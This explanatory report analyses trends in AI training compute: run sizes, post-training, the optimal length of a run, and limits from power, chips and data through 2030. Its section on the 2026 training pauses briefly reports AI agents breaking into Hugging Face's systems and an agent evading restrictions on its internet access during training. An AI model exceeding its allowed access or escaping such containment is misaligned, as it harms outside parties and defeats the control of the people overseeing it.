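| 1 × 10²⁸ | 8.5-fold | 4.9-fold |

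If no one had exceeded Grok 4, the record would not have risen for 17 months and would be about a tenth of its trend value. An earlier stall began in late 2016, but fast growth resumed afterward.

Some increase is likely, because developers have so many more chips. At 40% utilisation, an on-trend run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 1.6 million H100s for 90 days with 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers, because the chip's peak speed is then twice as high. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The whole site could complete the 16-bit run in 96 days. But it was still expanding in 2026, and its owner had agreed to rent part of it to Anthropic, so its full capacity was probably not available for one run.

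OpenAI's total stock of chips gives another rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that it was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it grew steadily during 2024, it was about 200,000 in the middle of that year, when OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, and 8.5 times as large by the end of 2025. A run at that point that used the same share of the stock as GPT-4.5, for the same length of time, would have used 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

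An on-trend run is only just within that range, although one that started later in 2026 would have had more chips available. Informal guesses about the largest models of 2026, which also start from chip supply, tend to fall around 10²⁷ FLOP. Such calculations show only what a developer could have done, not how it divided its chips between one large run, many experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could instead do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once.

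### GPT-5 and the move away from pre-training

More chips need not mean a larger run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. That would make it the first GPT model to use less compute than its predecessor. Each earlier whole-numbered version had used about 100 times as much as the one before. A GPT-5 on that pattern would have needed roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer.

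Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training covers everything after it, including reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

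In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a threefold saving would have made a smaller model attractive.

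OpenAI could have made an even better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, each of which takes more time and compute on a larger model. It also requires suitable tasks and data that people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then used it to train a smaller one.

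These arguments explain why OpenAI might have chosen a smaller run, but they do not measure GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI's assumptions about earlier reasoning models provide a partial check. Its spending breakdown allowed 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and assumed that training a reasoning model from it added 1% to 30%. If GPT-5 had a similar base and reinforcement learning stage, its total would be at most 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the low estimate for GPT-4.5. Even with a base of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reinforcement learning would have to use 1.4 times as much compute as pre-training to reach that estimate. Epoch AI's judgement is probably right unless OpenAI used a much larger base model or had already scaled up reinforcement learning far more than Epoch AI assumed.

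#### The prediction for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would reverse the decline and probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training compute could grow very quickly only while it was a small part of total training compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months.

Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units of compute, while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months. After four months, the total has risen by only 9%. After eight months, post-training equals pre-training and the total has doubled. After a year, post-training would be 1,000 units and the total would be 11 times its original size. Another tenfold increase in post-training would then require nearly ten times as many chips or a run nearly ten times as long. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to last little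 more than a year, after which developers would again have to expand the whole run to make progress. It added that its forecast could be wrong if good pre-training data or reinforcement learning tasks were in short supply.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains unconfirmed. It is probably correct, because matching the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5 in 90 days would take about 87,000 H100s, only 5% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. But GPT-6 could fulfil the prediction and still fall far short of the fivefold trend, for example if it used twice as much compute as GPT-4.5.

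### What counts as one run?

Whether an estimate includes later stages hardly mattered when pre-training made up 99% of the total, but it matters now. In the example above, counting only pre-training would show no growth in a year when the whole run grew 11-fold. Switching from one count to the other partway through a series would look like a break in the trend.

The growth of the total is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares:

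$$g_C = s_P\,g_P + s_R\,g_R$$

Here *g* is the proportional growth rate at a given moment, *s* is a share of the total, *P* is pre-training and *R* is reinforcement learning. At first *s_R* is close to zero, so the total grows at about the same rate as pre-training. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate, the total grows at about the rate of reinforcement learning instead. Growth in the total can therefore speed up during the changeover, even if the developer's stock of chips grows at a constant rate.

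A developer can also separate the stages in time, releasing a model after pre-training and returning to the same base months later for more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model to avoid counting the same pre-training twice, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But when a developer releases several improved versions of one base, their combined training has no single completion date to plot on a trend line. Epoch AI notes that some regulations may count each released version separately, which matters for laws such as the EU AI Act that apply extra rules above a compute threshold.

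#### Synthetic data

Many developers train on text that another model has written, and Epoch AI asks whether the compute for the larger model should then count towards the smaller one. There are two costs to consider. One is generating the text, which takes only a forward pass of the larger model, or 2 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of the 6 for training. If the larger model has ten times as many active parameters and writes all of the training text, the ratio of generation to training is:

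$$\frac{2 \times 10N \times D}{6 \times N \times D} \approx 3.3$$

Generating the data would then take more than three times as much compute as training on it once, and the usual 6*ND* formula would exclude all the compute used for generation. In practice, only part of the text is synthetic, and a developer can reuse that part for several models, so the average generation compute per model is lower.

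Training the larger model also takes compute. Adding that compute to the total makes sense if the developer built the larger model only to help train smaller ones. It makes less sense if the larger model was also a product. And if the larger model was used to train five smaller models, a sum over all five would count its training five times. Developers rarely disclose enough to settle such cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

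#### Compute spent on answers

Training compute excludes the compute used to answer users' questions, since the total would otherwise keep rising for as long as people used the model. Reasoning models complicate this, because a developer can now improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer as well as by training it more. During reinforcement learning, the model also generates long attempts to learn from. These count as training compute, although the calculations are nearly identical to those for answering a user's question.

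OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but its total compute for research and training appears to have grown between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that spending on this compute, which includes experiments and unreleased models, rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. If each dollar bought 49% more computing, in line with the recent improvement in chips, the amount of compute would have risen about 2.7-fold. OpenAI's total stock of chips, which also serves its users, grew 4.4-fold by the end of 2025.

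Final runs make up a fairly small part of these budgets. Multiplying the chip-hours for GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. The true range is probably narrower, because all three inputs are unlikely to have been at the same extreme. A developer with this much compute outside its largest run could make that run several times larger without buying more chips, if it was willing to do fewer experiments.

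For a forecast of the largest final run, the best count is pre-training plus all further training of the released model, with synthetic data listed separately where the amount is known. This is closest to what the older estimates measured, since later training stages added so little to them. A forecast of general AI progress could reasonably count all research compute, but its growth rate should then come from data on all research compute too. Applying the 5x trend for final runs to a starting value for all research compute would not give a sound forecast of either.

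### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of events before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It did not publish the size of that run, which could have been far below or above the record.

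Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused only its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so OpenAI was making new models available to outsiders again within two months, but it may have done most of that model's training before the pause.

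Delays of this length have little effect on the trend. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and every run slips by two weeks, the largest run at any later date is about 6% smaller than it would have been. A six-week delay makes it 17% smaller. In the break equation, a pause slightly lowers the line without changing its slope. The effect could be even smaller, because a developer can use the idle chips for other work and keep buying new ones, then catch up with a larger run.

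Over time, a lower growth rate would leave the largest run much further below the old trend than a short delay would. If growth fell from fivefold to threefold a year, the largest run would be 40% smaller than on the old trend after one year and 78% smaller after three. Public data could not distinguish a slowdown from a delay at first, because a delay of a few weeks and the first year of threefold growth would each put the largest run below the old trend by less than the usual error in a single estimate.

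Repeated pauses would change the trend, even if each were short. If developers lost six weeks every year and never made up the time, growth would fall from fivefold to about 4.2-fold a year. Two months of interruptions in a single year are not enough to show such a pattern.

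## How long do training runs last, and how long could they usefully last?

The largest language models of 2023 to 2025 mostly took about three months to train, whereas AlexNet took less than a week in 2012. A run that lasts for years relies on outdated chips and methods, so a rival that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that, for this reason, runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expected the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth would slow once runs reached the limit unless developers added chips faster.

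### How much longer have runs become?

The training times below come from Epoch AI's table of notable models published between 2010 and July 2025.

| Date | Model | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet | 5.5 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | 21 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 15 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 64 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 100 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 89 |
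| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 90 |

Training time rose about 16-fold from AlexNet to Grok 3, or 1.25-fold a year. Epoch AI finds growth of 1.2-fold a year across all notable models since 2010, except those made by further training an existing model.

Training times have grown faster among the largest language models. In 2025, Epoch AI examined the 38 models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time and had a known training time. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, runs double in length about every two years.

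The training times come mostly from developers' own reports. Epoch AI records elapsed time rather than chip-hours, and includes every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning. It has training times for only 558 of the 3,731 models in its database.

Training time has not grown steadily at its average rate of 1.4-fold a year. It grew sixfold in the three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then levelled off. Six models in the table of notable models used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have a known training time. They date from March 2023 (GPT-4) to February 2025 (Grok 3), and all took between 89 and 104 days. Extending Epoch AI's trend line back from the date on which Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit gives about 64 days for March 2023 and 123 days for February 2025, so GPT-4 was well above the trend and Grok 3 well below it. Six models are too few to prove that growth has stopped, and GPT-4.5,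 which Epoch AI thinks took 90 to 165 days, is consistent with either a plateau or continued growth.

Some smaller models took longer to train. Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took 180 days but used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. LG's EXAONE 4.0, the newest model in the table, took 133 days in 2025 and used less than 1% of Grok 3's compute. A developer with few chips can partly compensate by training for longer. The longest run in the table, at 296 days, was for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game *Dota 2*.

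### Why a later start can be better

The idea of finishing a long calculation sooner by waiting for faster hardware is older than large AI models. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a partly humorous 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on a current computer would then finish about three months sooner if the researcher waited a year, bought a faster computer and ran the calculation on it for 26 months. At this rate of improvement, waiting only helps with calculations that would take more than 26 months on current hardware.

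Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date. It buys all its chips when the run starts and uses them until the deadline. If price-performance improves at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years yields

$$C(L) = K\,L\,e^{-gL}$$

where *K* depends on the budget and on how good chips will be at the deadline. The factor *L* is the running time, and the exponential is the penalty for buying chips *L* years before the deadline. Its derivative is

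$$\frac{dC}{dL} = K\,e^{-gL}\,(1 - gL)$$

which is zero when *L* = 1/*g*. For shorter runs, the extra running time from an earlier start outweighs the worse chips. For longer runs, the worse chips cost more than the extra time is worth.

Sevilla and colleagues assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, so its annual growth rate, *g*, is ln 2 ÷ 2.46, or about 0.28. The best length for a training run is then 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6 years.

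| Length of run | Chip price-performance, relative to chips at the deadline | Compute, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 58% |
| 2 years | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 years | 37% | 100% |
| 5 years | 25% | 94% |
| 7 years | 14% | 75% |

A seven-year run would start with chips so poor that it would achieve less in total than a two-year run.

### From 3.6 years to nine months

Better chips are only one reason to wait. Algorithms improve too, so a later run gets more out of each operation, and budgets have been rising. These gains multiply, so their continuous growth rates add up, and every additional reason to wait shortens the best run. Sevilla and colleagues worked out four cases:

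| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate *g* | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Hardware and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues' headline limit of 14 to 15 months is the second case. They took their rate of algorithmic improvement from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. They called this rate the biggest uncertainty in their calculation and suspected that some algorithms were improving faster.

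Epoch AI's 2025 update used the same case with newer estimates, 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware:

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} = \frac{1}{1.10 + 0.30} \approx 0.72 \text{ years} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

The higher estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for almost all of the reduction from 14.6 months and most of the uncertainty. The limit is 12 months if algorithms improve 2-fold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, and under 6 months if they improve 6-fold, the upper end. Epoch AI's interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The hardware estimate matters much less. With the 1.49-fold annual improvement in hardware since 2023 that Epoch AI now reports, the limit is 8.0 months.

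Epoch AI estimated when runs would reach the limit by repeatedly sampling a trend in training time and a maximum length from their ranges and calculating when the two would meet. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

#### Adding chips during the run

Neither the 14-to-15-month limit nor the nine-month limit accounts for rising budgets. Epoch AI leaves them out because it thinks a developer can probably add newly bought chips partway through a run, given enough engineering work, and so does not need to delay the start until it has more money. Sevilla and colleagues showed that when hardware progress is the only other factor, allowing such additions brings the best length back to 3.6 years, however fast the budget grows.

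The result is different when algorithms also improve and the developer has to choose its algorithm at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, using a derivation by Sebastian DeLorenzo. The best length *L* solves

$$g_H\,G\,(G + g_S)\,L + g_S\,g_I\,\bigl(e^{GL} - 1\bigr) = G^2$$

where *g_H*, *g_S* and *g_I* are the growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and the budget, and *G* is the sum of *g_H* and *g_I*. With the 2022 inputs, *L* is 10.2 months, well below 14.6. When the budget is growing, much of the computing power arrives late in the run, whenever the run began. Starting later therefore sacrifices relatively little compute, while all of the compute benefits from the better algorithm.

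The same correction would lower the nine-month limit. The equation gives about 6.9 months with Epoch AI's 2025 rates for algorithms and hardware and a budget that grows 2.4-fold a year, as training costs did up to 2023. The 1.4-fold trend line would have crossed that limit around September 2026 instead of May 2027.

These limits apply to effective compute, which is FLOP weighted by the quality of the algorithm. A developer that wanted only the highest FLOP count could train for more than three years, but its model would be worse than one from a shorter run that started later.

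### How well do the assumptions hold?

Developers lose little effective compute when a run is a few months shorter or longer than the best length. With the 2025 inputs, the best length is 8.6 months, and runs of six and twelve months each deliver about 94% of the effective compute of a run that long. Even a three-month run delivers 67%. A developer can therefore train for six months and spend the other two and a half on experiments with little loss to the final model.

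This weakens one of Sevilla and colleagues' arguments. They accepted that developers may not work to fixed deadlines or choose a run's length deliberately, but argued that because many developers start runs at different times, the one whose run was closest to the best length should release the largest model in any quarter, and the others would fall behind. That would be true if developers had similar budgets. In practice, a developer with 50% more chips and a three-month run would match the effective compute of a rival that had chosen the best length.

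The assumption about the cost of chips is more doubtful. The calculation charges the full price of the hardware to a single run, but a developer can use the chips afterwards to train the next model or serve customers. A short run on many chips therefore costs far less than the calculation implies. A developer that rents chips pays only for the hours it uses, so in theory its best plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number of them. Only the difficulty of splitting one run across so many chips prevents this. Sevilla and colleagues said they did not expect their calculation to apply to a developer that rents a small fraction of the available chips.

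Several other considerations favour shorter runs. If progress is unpredictable, committing chips to one project for a long time is risky. Equipment also fails. Meta reported that, while training its language model OPT-175B, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than one or two days without a failure that needed attention. Above all, a company that releases its model sooner can win customers sooner, and the calculation does not include this benefit.

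So the limit is better evidence that developers will avoid multi-year runs than that they will choose nine-month ones. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives an even shorter practical range, with runs rarely exceeding six months.

#### A test against past runs

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023), written in a mentorship programme that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students, compared the calculation with data on actual runs. Of 746 runs in the combined dataset, 95 had enough information for most of the tests. The longest took six months, which ruled out only the shortest of the proposed limits, by then revised to 5.4 months. (Epoch AI's current table has longer runs, including OpenAI Five, which exceeded even the later nine-month limit.)

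The study found little sign that developers chose the length of a run the way the calculation assumes. On average, they used chips released 2.54 years earlier, which roughly halved the computing speed they got per dollar. Longer runs did not use less cost-effective chips than shorter ones from the same year, except in 2016, which had only four data points. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, said hardware and algorithms improve too unpredictably for researchers to plan around the improvements. New chip generations also arrive only every one or two years, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing.

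The study reports more than 95% confidence that the calculation does not accurately describe past decisions, and 85% confidence that this will remain true of future ones, but it still describes the limits as plausible. Extending the noisy trend in each year's longest training run gives a length of only about 6.6 months for 2030.

The evidence about old chips is less relevant to the largest runs, because the study's separate analysis of large runs included everything above 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200,000 times less than GPT-4 used. The study also found that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar, and concluded that developers were not trying to maximise it. But the calculation predicts the same pattern whenever runs are shorter than the best length, so this finding is evidence that developers stop early, not that the upper limit is wrong.

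Epoch AI largely conceded the point about motives in a later reply posted under the study. As Epoch understood it, developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. It maintained that a limit of about a year would still be roughly binding while hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had. It added that training times for notable models had grown about 30% a year over the previous decade. At that rate, training runs would lengthen from the 90 days typical at the time to nine months by 2030, three years later than the central date in the 2025 update.

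The evidence that developers followed the calculation became weaker after an error was corrected. With improving hardware, algorithms and budgets, the corrected optimum is 6.5 months, about three times as long as PaLM's 64-day run. In a comment on *The longest training run* (2022), one of its authors had said that actual training times were not far from the calculated optimum, but the version of the table posted there gave 2.5 months for this case because it used a wrong value for budget growth.

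### Does a new run have to start from scratch?

The limit would be much longer if a developer could adopt better algorithms partway through a run. Algorithmic progress would then no longer be a reason to delay the start; only hardware progress would be, as in the 3.6-year case. Several readers raised this objection in the discussion of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. They can later load a checkpoint onto newer chips and continue with a different training method. According to the EleutherAI members, OpenAI changed GPT-4's hardware in the middle of training, which made the run longer.

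Another commenter replied that such changes can cause problems. New chips differ from old ones in memory, connection speed and the number formats they handle well, so a network designed for the old chips may use the new ones poorly. A change of number format can make training unstable. Early mistakes may also leave a model with flaws that later training cannot remove.

During OpenAI Five's long training run, OpenAI repeatedly altered the network and the training settings, and adapted the system to new versions of the game. It then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun needed only 20% as much training as the original to win 98% of its games against it. OpenAI could not have started with that design because it had learned what worked from the first run. Starting over can save a lot of training once a better design exists, but the saving could be much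 smaller for a language model whose design changes less.

Developers now seem to release several models from one pre-training run in some cases and start a new run in others. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* (2026), a personal blog post, quizzed models on dated news events to estimate when their pre-training data ended. The results suggested that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 up to the date of the post came from the same pre-training run, with data up to about December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models appeared to come from a different run than GPT-5.5. These are outsiders' guesses about which models share a base, and they don't show how long the base took to train.

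OpenAI has published more direct evidence that a developer can make progress without better pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The measure began improving again with GPT-5.3. Differences in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

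When a developer makes a new model by further training one it has already published, Epoch AI leaves the time spent on the earlier model out of the new model's training duration. If a base took four months to train and three later releases each added two months, Epoch AI would record one four-month run and three two-month runs, even if the last release built on all ten months of training. Measured training times could therefore stay below nine months while the total time behind the best models kept growing.

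### What would a limit do to the growth of compute?

If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, removing that factor leaves

$$5 \div 1.4 \approx 3.6$$

so compute would grow 3.6-fold a year and double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. The range for growth in duration, 1.3 to 1.5, gives 3.3-fold to 3.8-fold. After three years at the lower rate, the largest run would be 46 times its starting size instead of 125 times.

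Epoch AI estimated the remaining growth more directly in an unpublished draft. For 19 large language models with known training compute and duration, it calculated how much compute the same chips would have delivered in one year. This amount grew 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), compared with 4.8-fold for actual training compute. The interval includes 3.6 but also allows for a much sharper slowdown.

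Developers could avoid the slowdown by increasing the computing power behind each run fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold. After three years, they would need about 2.7 times as much capacity as if runs had kept getting longer. They could build larger clusters or spread one run across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, according to the draft.

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the largest known training runs grew at close to the old rate for about two years without getting longer. Grok 3 used 17 to 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 one uses, although its run was five days shorter. That is growth of 4.3-fold to 5-fold a year. This pair of models may not be typical, especially as xAI built its cluster unusually quickly.

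If the largest runs have stayed at about three months, developers still have room to lengthen them. Going from 90 days to 8.6 months would raise compute 2.9-fold on the same chips, about as much as eight months of growth at fivefold a year. Developers could make that gain only once, and many would probably stop well before 8.6 months because effective compute changes little near the best length.

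## What could end the present growth rate?

Leaving aside voluntary pauses, fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs will most likely end because developers cannot afford to continue it, probably between 2028 and 2030. Chip production, electric power and construction time limit how fast developers can expand even when they can pay. A shortage of text would make larger runs less useful but not impossible.

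Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated each physical limit separately. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Its ranges for a single run in 2030 are below. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Constraint | Available to one run | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
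|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

Latency is the delay as data pass through a network's layers one after another. Each batch has to finish before the next starts, which limits how many batches a very large model can process in a run. Epoch AI considered this limit distant.

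The study started from the largest runs of 2024, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed they would grow fourfold a year for six years, which gives 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4 was already ahead of that path in 2025. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029. Threefold annual growth would reach it at the end of 2030. The study's central result therefore supports continued fast growth, but not five more years at the present rate.

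Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also argues that growth can probably continue to 2030, and that the most credible reasons for a change are investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems automating much of their own research and development.

### Electric power

Epoch AI expected power to become the first binding constraint. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, or 27 MW in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. The study expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

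27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

The last factor is doubtful because the largest runs stayed at about three months from 2023 to early 2025. If they don't get longer, the same run would need about 17 GW.

On the supply side, the study projected that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW left for AI after other uses. If the leading company had a third of that 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run would have about 8 GW.

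Power for AI has grown faster than the study projected. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That would be about as much as the study's central estimate for the leading company in 2030. Worldwide, AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

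Getting enough electricity in time is a harder problem than paying for it. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for a 2030 training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new US generators recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line typically takes about ten years.

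The hardest part of meeting the power demand may be supplying enough to a single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 Epoch AI paper, projected that the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The largest US power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

A developer could instead use data parallelism to spread a run across several sites on different grids. Epoch AI calculated that the signal delay around an 11,000 km loop of fibre would still allow runs of up to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The connections would also need enough bandwidth, which Epoch AI expected to cost little compared with the chips.

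### Chip production

In 2024, the main obstacles to making more AI chips were packaging and memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Packaging plants take time to equip and staff, and memory makers had almost sold out their production until 2026. By contrast, the Nvidia H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of processor.

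Epoch AI projected from planned expansions of packaging and memory production that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Chips would also get 44% faster each year, so the total computing power produced would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

Actual growth has been in the upper half of that range. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth can also be uneven from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

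Demand for computing capacity still exceeded supply in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. The increase does not show whether the shortage was caused by memory, packaging, power or finished data centres. Scarcity also raises the opportunity cost of a large training run, because the developer could use the same chips to serve paying customers.

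How many chips would the 2030 run need? At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation for nine months:

2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 270 × 86,400) ≈ 21 million H100s

Such a run would need about as much AI computing capacity as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity sold will reach roughly 340 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, and the run would need about 6% of it. Chip production would then allow a run of this size before 2030, if buyers could afford all the chips sold.

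### Data

Text could run short sooner than chips. If a developer trains on *D* tokens and wants *r* tokens for each parameter, the model should have *D*/*r* parameters. Substituting this into the *C* ≈ 6*ND* rule gives

$$C \approx \frac{6D^2}{r}$$

The study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. At the ratio recommended under the Chinchilla scaling laws, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, training a model once on all of that text would take about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Compute at this ratio grows with the square of the amount of data, so tripling the data with images and video would allow nine times as much compute. The study's range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much of this material is useful or how many text tokens an image is worth.

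The ratio *r* may be much higher for current models. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong forum post, Nesov (2025) cites measurements on mixture-of-experts models. These measurements put the best ratio of tokens to active parameters at about six times that of an ordinary model when one parameter in 32 is active. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter to be best for Llama 3.1 405B, so Nesov suggests about 240 for a mixture-of-experts model with that share active.

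With 240 tokens per parameter, one pass through the indexed web supports only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the fivefold trend implies for December 2026. In an experiment that Nesov cites, using the same data up to five times was almost as good as having five times as much new data. Five passes would raise the limit 25-fold, to about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is optimistic, because much of the web is of little use for training. The largest disclosed datasets in Nesov's comparison have 36 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens would support only 10²⁷ FLOP at the same ratio. Another forum member suspected that repetition would help less at this scale, since very large datasets already contain many explanations of the same ideas in different words.

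Scarce data reduces what each extra FLOP achieves, which makes a larger run harder to justify to investors, but it does not physically prevent one. A developer can still train a bigger model on fewer tokens than is ideal, use more reinforcement learning, or have a model write new training text. Epoch AI estimated that synthetic text good enough to replace natural data might double the total compute, but called the estimate very speculative.

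### What could the largest data centre train?

Suppose that the owner of Colossus 2 used all of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents for one run at 40% utilisation:

1.5 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A nine-month run would total 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations. These figures assume 16-bit numbers. An entirely 8-bit run could reach about twice as much, but over nine months that would still be only about a seventh of the 2024 study's estimate of what would be feasible by 2030.

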